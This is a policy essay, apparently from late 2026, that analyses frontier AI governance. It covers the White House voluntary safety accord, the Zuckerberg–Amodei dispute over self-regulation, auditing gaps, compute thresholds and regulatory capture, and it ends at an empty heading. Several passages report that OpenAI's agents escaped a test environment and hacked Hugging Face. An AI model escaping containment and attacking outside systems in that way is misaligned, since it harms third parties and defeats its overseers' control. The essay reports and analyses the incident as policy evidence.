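A company can undermine a good policy without changing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but finds that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a danger will probably pay more attention to how Meta treated the last critic than to the policy. xAI also left its framework unchanged but fell short of it when releasing Grok 4.

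Companies have also relaxed their rules about who may use their models. Many once broadly prohibited military work, but Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that this had changed, pointing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Military work is not necessarily unsafe, and a company may have good reasons to support a democratic government, but the change shows that a company can lift a ban it imposed on itself whenever it wants.

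The most serious evidence about conduct concerns OpenAI, whose agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The escape alone is fairly weak evidence about culture, because even a careful company can miss an unknown flaw. However, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored warnings from staff. If that is right, it is strong evidence of a poor safety culture. Outsiders cannot easily check the report, because the investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine its response.

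OpenAI halted the rollout of a model in September 2026. A halt delays revenue and gives competitors time to catch up, so it is better evidence of restraint than a commitment in a safety framework. But by then California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the hack, and OpenAI had strong reason to avoid a second incident. The halt shows that the company could stop a rollout when it was under outside scrutiny, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without that scrutiny.

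## The White House accord of September 2026

Before the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered requiring developers to get government approval for new AI systems, but chose to ask for their cooperation instead. On 2 June the president signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had personally objected to the longer period and that the technology industry was pressing Trump over the order's scope. Trump had cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to "get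 in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026).

Officials had until 1 August to design the details of the framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework stayed secret, outsiders could not tell what a participating company had agreed to show the government.

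That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a three-step plan that included a slowdown coordinated between companies and countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Amodei did not want a complete halt, but he said even a freeze would leave plenty to do, because companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value.

### Zuckerberg's reply

Mark Zuckerberg answered Amodei, without naming him, in a post on X on 15 September. It is the clearest recent statement of the appeal to responsible culture by the head of a frontier developer. Put together from the accounts by ABC News and Quiroz-Gutierrez, the argument runs roughly as follows:

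1. People will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so labs already have a strong reason to fix them.
2. Companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
3. Every lab therefore has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and "the ability to take its own actions to ensure that happens".
4. Meta had already acted this way when it delayed its Muse agent for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote.
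5. One of the best ways to stay safe is to spend most of a company's computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, which means AI that builds better versions of itself. Meta was doing so.

On this view nobody needs to coordinate a slowdown, because each company will slow down when it should.

The first two steps of Zuckerberg's argument rest on self-interest. The incentive from customers is real but doesn't extend to people who never bought the product. The incentive from liability is less settled than he implied. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, when it prepared to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm done by chatbots. OpenAI also faces a class action over its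 agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the courts agree, Zuckerberg's argument from liability will be stronger. Until they decide, a company could treat the uncertainty as a reason for caution or as a fair chance that it won't have to pay.

Step 3 refers to culture through the word "responsibility", but Zuckerberg and Amodei's real disagreement is about "ability". Any lab can slow down, but in February Amodei's company had dropped its promise to pause because it did not think it could sustain one while careless rivals carried on. Zuckerberg did not explain why Meta's position would be different.

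His example does not settle this, because Muse is a consumer product and self-interest alone could explain the delay. Amodei was worried about AI escaping human control, which could happen in a lab before there are any customers to complain. The remark about not waiting for everyone else is a fair reply to a company that uses coordination as an excuse for doing nothing, but Anthropic says it also held back its Mythos model voluntarily for four months. The companies disagree about whether such voluntary delays will be enough when they have much more to lose by waiting.

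The promise about computing power is also hard to assess. Meta gave no figure beyond a "significant majority". A company that puts 20% of its computing power into self-improving AI devotes as much to it as a lab that has a fifth of the computing power and does nothing else.

### Huang and existing law

Jensen Huang spoke at the same conference as Amodei on 15 September. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of these developers and would lose sales in a slowdown. He called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" and argued that new laws were unnecessary. Two days later, at an event King Charles held in Scotland, he made a more careful argument. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him as saying that AI is a technology, not a product, so lawmakers should regulate the products that companies build with it. Sectors such as healthcare and transport already have their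 own rules. He added that authorities should watch for cases where a use of AI "goes wrong" and pass new laws where they are needed.

So Huang's position in Scotland was closer to saying that existing law is mostly enough than to saying that companies need no law. This part of his case does not rely on companies behaving well, because a medical regulator can act against a careless one.

Huang's argument has a large gap. He blamed AI's current security problems on products that companies had released before they were ready, and he recommended strict testing in sealed laboratories. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, where no customer was using a product and no sector's regulator was in charge, so rules for hospitals or cars would not have covered the attack. He also compared AI to an aeroplane engine that is not ready for release, but an engine maker needs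 a regulator's certificate as well as its own tests.

| Claim | Made by | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers will reject agents that misbehave | Zuckerberg | Self-interest |
| Companies face liability for harm | Zuckerberg | Self-interest, created by law |
| Each lab is responsible for its own pace | Zuckerberg | Culture |
| Meta delayed Muse without waiting for others | Zuckerberg | Both: "the right thing for people and for us" |
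| Most of Meta's computing power goes to serving people | Zuckerberg | Both, since serving users is also Meta's business |
| Companies can solve safety problems themselves | Huang | Culture and technical skill |
| Sectors that use AI already have rules | Huang | Existing law |

### What the companies signed

Two weeks after Zuckerberg's post, he and Amodei both signed a voluntary agreement titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump published it on the evening of 29 September, after inviting technology executives to lunch at the White House that day. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use it. Trump and Huang also signed the accord, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for SpaceX, which now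 owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, were not among the six companies that signed.

The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to what Zuckerberg had written in reply to Amodei. The accord contains little of the coordination Amodei had asked for, beyond regular meetings to work out shared standards. Trump had also rejected much of the international part of Amodei's proposal. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do more while America was ahead.

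The companies committed themselves to four steps, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describe:

1. Put in place "robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
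2. Give an internal team the power to make sure those controls work.
3. Bring in an independent outside auditor to assess the controls.
4. Form an independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff keep the books, an internal team tests how they do it, an outside firm audits the results, and the auditors report directly to a board committee, not through the chief executive. But for companies listed on an American stock exchange, the law requires the audit, the auditor checks the books against accounting standards, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does the job badly. The accord has a similar structure but no such law, standards or regulator.

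Having an auditor report to the board is still sensible, because it gives staff a second way to get warnings to the board. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had warned about security months before the Hugging Face attack and that executives had not listened.

The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised to, according to an Associated Press story carried by NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Deutscher said the same of the internal controls and added that they do not always work. The commitments to an auditor of the controls and a board committee go further than the earlier joint pledges. But the accord is weaker in one respect than what companies promised in Seoul, because none of its four steps sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

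| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 20 by February 2025 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Experts help test models | Experts help test models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Promise to hold back a model | No | Yes, if it cannot stay below its own danger thresholds | No |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for a safety framework | None at signing; dates set in December |
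| Relation to law | Lasts until regulations cover the same issues | Companies follow their own frameworks | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law "over time" |

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Every sincere promise is morally binding, so this doesn't distinguish the accord from the 2023 and Seoul pledges. A president can informally press a company that breaks its word, for example through government contracts, but he can also choose not to, and the public has no right to make him.

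He said he was relying on the companies because "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Developers do know their models better than any official does, but the accord depends on an outside auditor, who would also have to get into them. If auditors can learn enough to judge a company's controls, a government inspector with the same access could too.

Trump said the authorities would "nab" people who misuse AI, and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue a company for deceiving the public, which is about as close as American law comes to enforcing a voluntary promise.

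The accord's sentence about codification reads in full: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do". The accord's wording is softer than that of the 2023 pledges, which the companies described as a stopgap until regulation. It sets no date or condition for regulation, so a company opposing a bill in 2028 could quote the same sentence to support its position.

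The politicians present were in no hurry to regulate either. Earlier on 29 September, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that agreement in Congress was elusive. Congress had not turned those proposals into a comprehensive law before they went out of date.

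### How people responded

Axios reporter Zachary Basu (2026) summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The libertarian Cato Institute was more welcoming. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but cautioned that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety research. That is a fair point in the accord's favour, because the companies can improve their controls without asking permission.

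Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, saying that only legal liability, regulation and changing the race between developers could reduce the risks. He argued that the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. The accord does not address this pressure, which is the main problem with Zuckerberg's case. A company can follow all four steps, learn from its auditor that a model is risky, and still have the same commercial reasons to release it before a rival does.

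The accord also falls short of the verified agreement on the pace of development that the sponsors of the state frontier AI laws had asked for in early September. It provides for outside auditors but sets no pace for them to verify.

The most practical criticism came from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. Schellman would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but her complaint is specific enough to check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who may audit a developer, what independence means or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or leave the most serious risks out of the audit's scope, and then publish a favourable report that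 customers would mistake for a judgement on the whole system.

Responsible Care's audits in the chemical industry had a similar weakness, since they covered management systems and not emission levels. Desai suggested minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. She wanted the signatories to set these expectations, which they could do without a new law, but the companies would then decide how independent their own auditors have to be.

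Some standards exist. AIUC, a start-up, released one for auditing AI in 2025 after consulting several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. An accountants' body now offers certification under it alongside a conventional security audit, with new technical tests of AI agents every quarter. Frequent retesting suits a fast-changing technology. But a certificate for an agent that a bank buys would still reveal little about what a developer's unreleased models can do inside the company.

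### What had happened by December

By 4 October, Trump had announced an oversight task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Clark, 2026, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

A month later there were doubts about whether the Commerce Department's AI safety centre was as independent as it is supposed to be. Its staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office at that office's request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A voluntary scheme without penalties depends heavily on officials feeling free to say that a company is failing, which is harder when they answer, even informally, to a White House that has praised the company's self-policing.

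On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the timetable:

| Date | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
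| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by independent board members |

After two months the accord had an overseer and a timetable, but auditing had not begun. The dates are an improvement, because an outsider can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. The White House's statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses the word "aim" only for the board meeting.

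The order of the dates is odd. Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have its own standards in place for the auditor to check. The board committee may meet on the day the standards come into force, when there will be hardly any record of compliance to review. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline and still have no audit findings by the spring.

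The first deadline also casts some doubt on premise 1, that companies already act responsibly. If all six companies already had a team with the power to check their safety controls, they could have said so in September. Some probably had one and regarded the date as a formality. The timetable does not show which, and the White House did not ask the companies to publish what they had before.

### Limits that developers proposed in November

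Amodei had said at the White House that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out what he thought a law should contain (Amodei, 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

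The waiting period is the most novel part. If a lab produces a new generation of models every six months and needs each generation to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. The law would slow the process that worries Amodei most without stopping companies from selling the models they have, and testers would get time with a model before it was used to build its successor.

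The evaluators matter at least as much. People working inside the lab could supply some of the evidence that the government would have struggled to get under Anthropic's draft bill. Under the September accord, the company picks and pays the auditor, and nobody outside can demand to see the findings. Sacks, who had fought the 90-day review in the spring, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

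OpenAI followed on 30 November with a proposal by Altman and Brockman for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

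The proposal falls between Altman's 2023 support for licensing and his 2025 warning against heavy-handed prior approval. As under licensing, a lab would need to prove something before it went further, but the labs would set the limits by agreement, so the proposal as it stands is still self-regulation. It does imply that a single lab's judgement about its own pace is not enough, which Zuckerberg had denied in September.

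Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit would presumably bar labs from going below a set score until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Such a limit is attractive because perplexity is easy to calculate and does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as dangerous.

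Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it as the measure would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This can make a model much better at, for example, breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A lab at the agreed limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models without breaking its promise.

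## Whether rules lag the technology and whether companies capture them

Jared Kaplan objected that labs could respect a perplexity limit while building more dangerous models. The same objection can apply to any rule with a number in it. Companies opposing a law often make the broader claim that fixed rules soon go out of date. Their critics reply that companies want to keep control of the rules, or to write rules that hurt their rivals. If fixed rules do go out of date quickly, the public may have to rely on companies' good practice, whatever it thinks of them. But a law may protect the public little better than a company's pledge if the critics are right.

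### How fast a threshold ages

Andreessen Horowitz supplied the numbers for a test of the lag claim in its August 2024 letter against SB 1047. The firm cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. It also said that at least three existing models had passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a level that none had reached 16 months earlier. The bill's main threshold was 10²⁶. At that growth rate, the time from one level to the other is

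t = ln(10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵)) ÷ ln(4.1) = 1.204 ÷ 1.411 = 0.85 years,

or about ten months. SB 1047 took more than seven months to get from its full text to the governor's veto, so a number that looked futuristic when Wiener introduced the bill could have been ordinary soon after it became law.

| Time since the last revision | Growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10 months | 3.2-fold |
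| 1 year | 4.1-fold |
| 2.5 years | 34-fold |
| 5 years | About 1,160-fold |

The firm misapplied the 3 × 10²⁵ figure, which in the bill covered only the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered. The three models the firm had in mind (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total. The firm predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, but no models were covered yet. Its general point about growth was still sound. A year later the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited Epoch AI's projection that around ten models would reach or exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026, with rapid growth after that.

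Andreessen Horowitz feared that the threshold would soon cover too many companies, but by December 2026 there was evidence that it could also miss important models. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. But some of the models below the threshold had, in Anthropic's words, "pushed the frontier of capabilities".

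California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic has to follow its safety framework if it has trained at least one model above it, but the law would not require the company to publish risk assessments when it releases a new model below the threshold. A single threshold can therefore be too low for the biggest models and too high for the most efficient ones.

### Rules that go stale and rules that do not

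The arithmetic is a strong argument against writing a fixed number into law and never updating it, but a much weaker one against a law that tells a developer to do something without specifying the method.

| Kind of rule | Example | What happens as models improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A number that decides whom the law covers | 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 | It soon catches too many models or too few |
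| A named test | A set of biology questions | It becomes useless once most models pass |
| A duty to test before release | SB 1047 | It still applies, and the developer can use a better test |
| A duty to follow one's own framework | SB 53 | It still applies, if the developer keeps the framework current |
| A duty to report incidents | SB 53 | It still applies, but the list of reportable incidents can miss a new kind |

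The claim that rules lag the technology is largely right about rules that require specific tests. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, so a law written in 2023 to require those tests would have produced little useful information. Incident-reporting rules lag less, but California's list of reportable incidents, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

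Andreessen Horowitz cites the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s as a warning, and those rules clearly did become outdated. Exporters needed a licence for any computer that could perform more than a set number of theoretical operations per second. The firm notes that an iPhone 14 can perform 15.8 trillion a second, so the old limits would classify it as a strategic weapon. The comparison is loose, because that figure is for the phone's specialised AI circuits. But the limit did lag behind computer speeds, and a rule meant for weapons laboratories would eventually have covered computers bought by ordinary shoppers.

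Legislators can reduce the problem by letting an agency revise the threshold. The amended SB 1047 would have had a state agency do so every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex. If the largest models grow 4.1-fold a year, the threshold would fall behind them by a factor of about four between yearly revisions, but by a factor of more than a thousand after five years without one.

SB 53 has a weaker mechanism for updating its definitions. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve", but the Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions each year, can only recommend changes. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* says that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and that the department should align its recommendations with any definition in federal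 law. This gives reviewers a standard for judging whether the threshold of 10²⁶ operations still picks out frontier models.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* accepts that SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue give it a clear scope for now, but says its definition of a frontier model needs improvement. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement did not amend the law, but it suggests that the law could change within five years.

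### Whether voluntary frameworks kept up better

If speed were the only test, voluntary frameworks would clearly be better than legislation, because companies can change a document faster than a legislature can. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy at least four times between October 2024 and April 2026, while California passed one law on frontier safety in that period.

But some of Anthropic's changes had little to do with keeping up with technology. For example, it dropped the promise to pause partly for competitive and political reasons. A framework that a company can revise quickly is as easy to weaken as it is to improve.

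Voluntary frameworks also fell behind the models they governed. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without a definitive way to measure its long-range autonomy, and Anthropic found that new models appeared before long laboratory studies could finish. These delays came from the science of testing, and companies face them with or without regulation.

Under SB 53, a company can revise its framework nearly as quickly as it could a voluntary one, because it still writes the framework itself. The claim that rules lag the technology therefore gives a company little reason to prefer a voluntary framework to a legally binding one. It better supports keeping thresholds and test methods out of statutes, or giving someone the power to revise them.

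Waiting to regulate also has risks. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, cite David Collingridge's "double-bind problem" of 1980, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is difficult to control. Legislators who wait for better information may get it too late to use it. The claim that rules lag the technology accounts only for the risk of acting too early.

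### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. An industry with enough political power can ask the state for subsidies, help in fixing prices, or rules that keep new competitors out. Companies may therefore want regulation, so their support for a law does not show that it will restrain them.

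Stigler's theory makes capture easy to suspect and hard to rule out. Nearly every law helps some company, and companies help write nearly every technical rule because they know things that officials do not. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which a company's profiting from a law is not enough to show capture. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

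Few of the disputes over AI rules clearly meet that standard.

| Episode | Did companies try to change the rule? | Did it move their way? | Did it move away from the public interest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU clause on text that seems human, 2022–23 | Yes, OpenAI objected in writing | Yes, Parliament left it out | Probably not, since the clause would have covered nearly every good language model |
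| Penalties before harm in SB 1047, 2024 | Yes, Anthropic asked for limits | Partly | Disputed |
| Independent audits in SB 53, 2025 | Yes, the industry lobbied to weaken the bill | Yes, legislators removed them | Probably, because outsiders lost a check on compliance |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | Yes, Anthropic wrote it | Not yet, as Congress has not passed it | Depends on the final text |

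The removal of audits from SB 53 comes closest to capture, given the industry lobbying that Winshell reported. But legislators also had other reasons to compromise, including the governor's veto of their previous attempt. Meeting the full standard for capture would require evidence of who asked for the audits to be removed, and why.

Kevin Wei and three colleagues looked for capture more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American rules. The most common answer, given in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials discuss. Thirteen interviewees mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Influence through the media and influence through companies' high status among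 officials each came up in seven interviews.

These figures count what experts chose to mention, so they don't show which channel changes policy most. The sample is small, and experts who worry about industry influence may be more willing to spend an hour talking about it. The interviews are most useful for describing what capture would look like. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about strict rules that protect large companies, which Stigler's readers might expect.

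Resisting a law can serve a company's interests much as writing one can. A developer that defeats an audit requirement keeps the right to decide how outsiders check its work, while one that supports an expensive audit may be able to pay for it more easily than its rivals. OpenAI has done something like both. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it in August 2026. We can't learn much about either position by counting both as proof of capture, so we need to look at what each change would do.

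### Sacks's charge

David Sacks became the best-known critic of the developers' 2026 proposals. He had left his post as White House AI czar in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. In September, after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, Sacks told them to go ahead without asking for anything in return. He argued that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he objected to their requests for an antitrust waiver, which he said they wanted so they could "form a cartel", and for a government approval process to replace product liability.

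Both requests have a plausible commercial motive. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly said a slowdown could freeze the leading labs' position. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker's argument is more convincing than an accusation of bad faith because it doesn't require guessing Amodei's motives, but for the same reason it falls short of the Carpenter and Moss standard.

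Whether Amodei's waiting period would preserve a lab's lead depends on which models it covers. Suppose each lab must wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. If the rule applies to each new generation at every lab, all the labs slow down by roughly the same amount, and a lab six months ahead stays about six months ahead. If it applies only to models stronger than any existing one, the leader waits while the others catch up. Sacks's criticism is reasonable for the first design but mostly wrong for the second.

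Rules can also hurt rivals in a more ordinary way, through the cost of complying. Suppose an audit costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million. A large company can therefore propose a rule that barely affects it but could ruin a small competitor. A revenue threshold prevents much of this. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the start-up would be exempt from them.

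Sacks made a version of this argument about Anthropic's draft bill, which set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models and could give well-funded labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a hundredfold gap equals a little over three years of growth.

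He is right that a computing threshold of 10²⁵ is low by the standards of 2026. But raising it to 10²⁷ to spare start-ups would also exempt most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year. Combining a low threshold with a revenue floor would work better, though it would still miss a small company with a dangerous model. None of this shows that Anthropic chose the number to hurt rivals, and it may have copied the EU's.

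Sacks's alternative relies on product liability and market pressure, which he said already discipline developers. But Andreessen Horowitz, which took his side in the argument over regulation, had told California that developers' liability under existing law was "limited". The firm explained that contracts govern most use of software and often prevent customers from suing for purely financial losses. From 9 December 2026, European rules treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. Americans who rely on liability to discipline AI companies should probably want a similar law.

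The other weakness is that Sacks would leave the companies in charge. In an interview that CBS News ran as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears about AI "a panic". According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument that weekend, saying that developers had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe. If Anthropic and OpenAI are too self-interested to help write a law, it is hard to see why the public should trust them to set their own standards without one.

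### Cohere's charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, also accused the leading labs of forming a cartel. But in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he wrote that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute was over who writes them. He objected to a few dominant companies asking for relief from competition law while setting the safety standards and the pace for everyone. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported the same position.

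Gomez's best evidence comes from finance. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to the ratings of three credit agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Gomez says there were still only three approved agencies 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages. He fears a few approved AI evaluators could end up in the same position. He also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law, which carmakers had won by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced their vehicles because the vehicles were complex and safety-critical.

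The concern about capture also applies to evaluators. Olson reports that critics distrust METR, which Anthropic has suggested as a possible evaluator, because of its financial and personal ties to the company. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the leading labs or accept free use of their models. Those ties don't prove that METR's findings are wrong, and people who understand frontier models have often worked at a frontier lab. But a company competing with Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let METR decide whether its own products are safe.

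Gomez's example is at least as strong an argument against self-regulation. The rating agencies had a conflict of interest because bond issuers paid them, and under the White House accord each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. A government could instead publish the qualifications for auditors, assign auditors to companies, and pay them from a fee on the whole industry. New evaluators could then qualify, and no developer could choose a lenient one.

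Cohere also has its own interests. It sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and strict rules from its larger rivals could raise its costs. In December 2025 its safety framework still had no conditions for halting development or deployment. Dismissing Gomez's argument because of these interests would be unfair, as would dismissing Amodei's because Anthropic might profit. But Cohere's position does mean that giving smaller developers a say in the rules would not guarantee strict standards.

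The developers' later proposals answer part of the cartel charge. Amodei's November plan called for a law, so Congress would write the standard and a government would enforce it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds Microsoft to the list. This could look like coordination, but fierce competitors might also agree because they see the same danger.

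Despite agreement on limits in general, Amodei's own plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejected Trump's view that no regulation is needed but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems the right response to a risk of capture. Legislators can take the companies' technical advice, publish what each company asked for, and let people with no stake in the industry decide.

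### What the 2021 model shows about commitments

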